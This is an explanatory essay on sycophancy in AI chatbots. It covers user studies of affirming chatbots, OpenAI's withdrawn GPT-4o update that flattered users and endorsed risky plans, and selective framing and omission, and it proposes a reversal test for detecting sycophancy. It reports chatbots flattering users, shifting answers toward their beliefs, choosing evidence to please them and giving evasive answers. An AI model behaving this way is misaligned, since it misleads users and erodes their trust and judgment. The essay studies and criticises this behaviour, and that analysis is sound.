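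When a user asks for only one side, the chatbot doesn't deceive them by giving it, but some of the effect on their attitudes may remain. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts seemed to be what made attitudes more extreme, and a list of facts is just as one-sided when the user has asked for it. The frustrated user may also forget, fifty messages later, that the chatbot has stopped mentioning the other side.

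Some people want affirmation because they are upset, and it does seem to make people feel more supported. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. Both versions had the same instructions on tone. People rated the affirming version 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validating them and recognising their strengths. They rated the two about equally for information.

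Another 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming one. These people were more likely than the rest to say they chose their chatbot because it understood them best. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so much of what people experience as being understood seems to come from agreement.

The longer-term results are less encouraging. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, those who regularly talked to the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single affirming conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more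 than a neutral conversation did. One affirming conversation may therefore do little harm, but there is some reason to worry about regular ones.

A request for comfort excuses a false answer less easily than a request for a persuasive essay does. A persuasive essay is still useful to a reader who knows it is one-sided. But someone who asks a chatbot to tell them everything will be fine wants to believe it, and the reassurance loses most of its value if they know the chatbot said it only because they asked. OpenAI rules out such reassurance even when it would calm the user. If someone who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model may not say it is sure she will.

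Some researchers doubt that sycophancy is always harmful. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project by Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral that separates numerical from verbal sycophancy. In numerical sycophancy, the model moves its answer away from the facts and toward the user's belief. For example, a model that would otherwise value a house at £350,000 might say £380,000 to an owner who believes it is worth £400,000. Verbal sycophancy is flattery, reassurance and a tone that makes the user feel good about the answer, whether or not it is right.

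The MIT researchers' distinction is close to the simple view's distinction between style and opinion, but they call both kinds sycophancy and suspect that the verbal kind can be useful. A new employee who lacks confidence might benefit from encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust a chatbot more without it. Their experiments vary both kinds in the chatbot's answers but have no results yet.

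Du and colleagues, by contrast, call sycophancy "inherently detrimental". The disagreement is partly over what the word means. Du and colleagues define sycophancy as excessive or uncritical alignment, which is a fault almost by definition, whereas the MIT group's verbal sycophancy includes reassurance that a person may need. The rest of the disagreement is over whether flattery helps people take in advice. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for that benefit and found no evidence of it.

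### What changed in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was meant to improve the model's manner. According to The Verge's *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*, OpenAI wanted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". It described the resulting model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can unsettle people and cause distress.

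The update seems to have increased both flattery and agreement. LaMontagne recalls that when users asked about a risky business idea, the model told them they were right. There is much less evidence that the model became better at matching each user's style, and OpenAI said that its instruction to match the user's "vibe" had not caused the problem. The episode is therefore good evidence that praise and agreement can increase together, but weak evidence against style matching.

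They may have increased together because of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks OpenAI had added to training. A click rates the whole reply, so a thumbs-up on the casual yes doesn't record whether the user liked the slang, the sympathy or being told they were right. Training on such clicks could strengthen all three, even if the developers only meant to improve the personality.

*Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* reports that OpenAI also thought memory could amplify sycophancy. Du and colleagues suggest why that would matter with the example of a user who plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. Telling the user "That's a great idea" might have little influence, but the same praise with a reference to their financial expertise and past conversations would probably raise their confidence more. Du and colleagues did not test this prediction.

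*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' rules, notes that OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this behaviour at the time. The update had nevertheless done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI kept the underlying model, GPT-4o, available in ChatGPT until February 2026. According to Silberling, it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model at that time.

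### Emphasis, omission and framing

A chatbot can move toward its user's opinion without stating an opinion or saying anything false. If asked about closing the high street to traffic, it might tell supporters that shop takings rose in a town that tried it, and tell opponents that deliveries there became harder. Both statements could be true, yet each group would become more confident in its existing view. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot that reported only true evidence could still mislead its user by selecting evidence that pleased her.

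A chatbot can also leave out a concern by simply doing what the user asks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is fed up with missing promotions asks for a resignation letter to hand in the next day, having previously said that saving for a home is a priority. OpenAI approves a reply that raises this priority before drafting anything, and counts writing the letter straight away as a violation. The letter wouldn't claim that quitting is wise, but writing it without comment goes along with the plan. Some people will disagree with OpenAI, since an adult who asks for a letter may not want to discuss their down payment.

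OpenAI treats withholding information as lying by omission if it would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Askell and colleagues forbid selective emphasis that creates a false impression, but they let Claude emphasise some things over others out of compassion. Their example is someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It could say that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

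This example is near the boundary between matching tone and matching opinion. The answer to the owner's question may well be yes, since the illness was preventable, but an owner who hears only about hindsight and grief could conclude that it is no. The reply is defensible because the owner can ask again and get a direct answer, and because nothing can now help the pet. If the owner has a second pet at risk of the same illness, however, omitting the yes matters a great deal. A workable rule is to count emphasis as opinion if it would change the answer the user takes away, and as style otherwise.

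### What a user with the opposite view would have heard

Anyone can apply the reversal test to a single reply by asking whether its substance would have been different if the user had held the opposite view. They can do this in their head or by sending the chatbot a second message. The substance is everything the reply gives the user reason to believe, including by implication or omission.

The casual "no" should pass the test, because the facts about antibiotics don't depend on which doctor the user is angry with. The selected facts about the high street fail, although every one of them is true. But the test gives the wrong result in some other cases.

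| Reply | Does the substance depend on the user's view? | Is it sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive essay for the side the user asked for | Yes | No |
| Friendly small talk about the user's favourite ice cream | Yes | No |
| The same lavish praise for everyone's work | No | Yes |
| A vague answer that avoids annoying either side | No | Yes |

The test can also wrongly flag honest replies as sycophantic if one compares their sentences instead of their conclusions. A user who thinks that antibiotics cure flu needs to hear that they don't work on viruses, while one who thinks that antibiotics never help anybody needs to hear that they treat bacterial infections. Honest replies to the two might share hardly any facts, even though they are consistent.

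The test can miss reassurance. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what the model thinks of a definition of the US electoral college and adds that it seems kind of bad. The reply that OpenAI labels sycophantic calls the definition great and says it needs no changes. That reply contradicts the user's stated view, and a user who liked the definition might have received the same one. It may still be sycophantic, because the user may have written the definition and be hoping to hear that it is good.

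The vague answer passes because it tells both sides equally little. Askell and colleagues call giving such answers epistemic cowardice and count it as a breach of honesty. To catch it, a test would also have to check whether the chatbot had a clearer answer to give.

Emotional amplification is even harder to detect by comparing replies to opposing messages. If a chatbot makes people on both sides of a quarrel angrier, it treats them equally, so the comparison shows no problem. Other messages have no useful opposite. People rarely tell a chatbot that they are not living in a simulation, and it is unclear what the opposite of grief for a pet would be.

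A second question that helps with some of these failures is whether the user would object if they learned how the chatbot had chosen its reply. This extends Askell and colleagues' rule of thumb about manipulation. It helps with a chatbot that praises everyone, because praise means little once the user learns that everybody gets it. But it doesn't help much with someone carried away by a grand idea, who may be delighted that the chatbot matched their excitement. In that case, one has to look at the effects on the person, such as whether they become more agitated as the conversation goes on and what they do afterwards.
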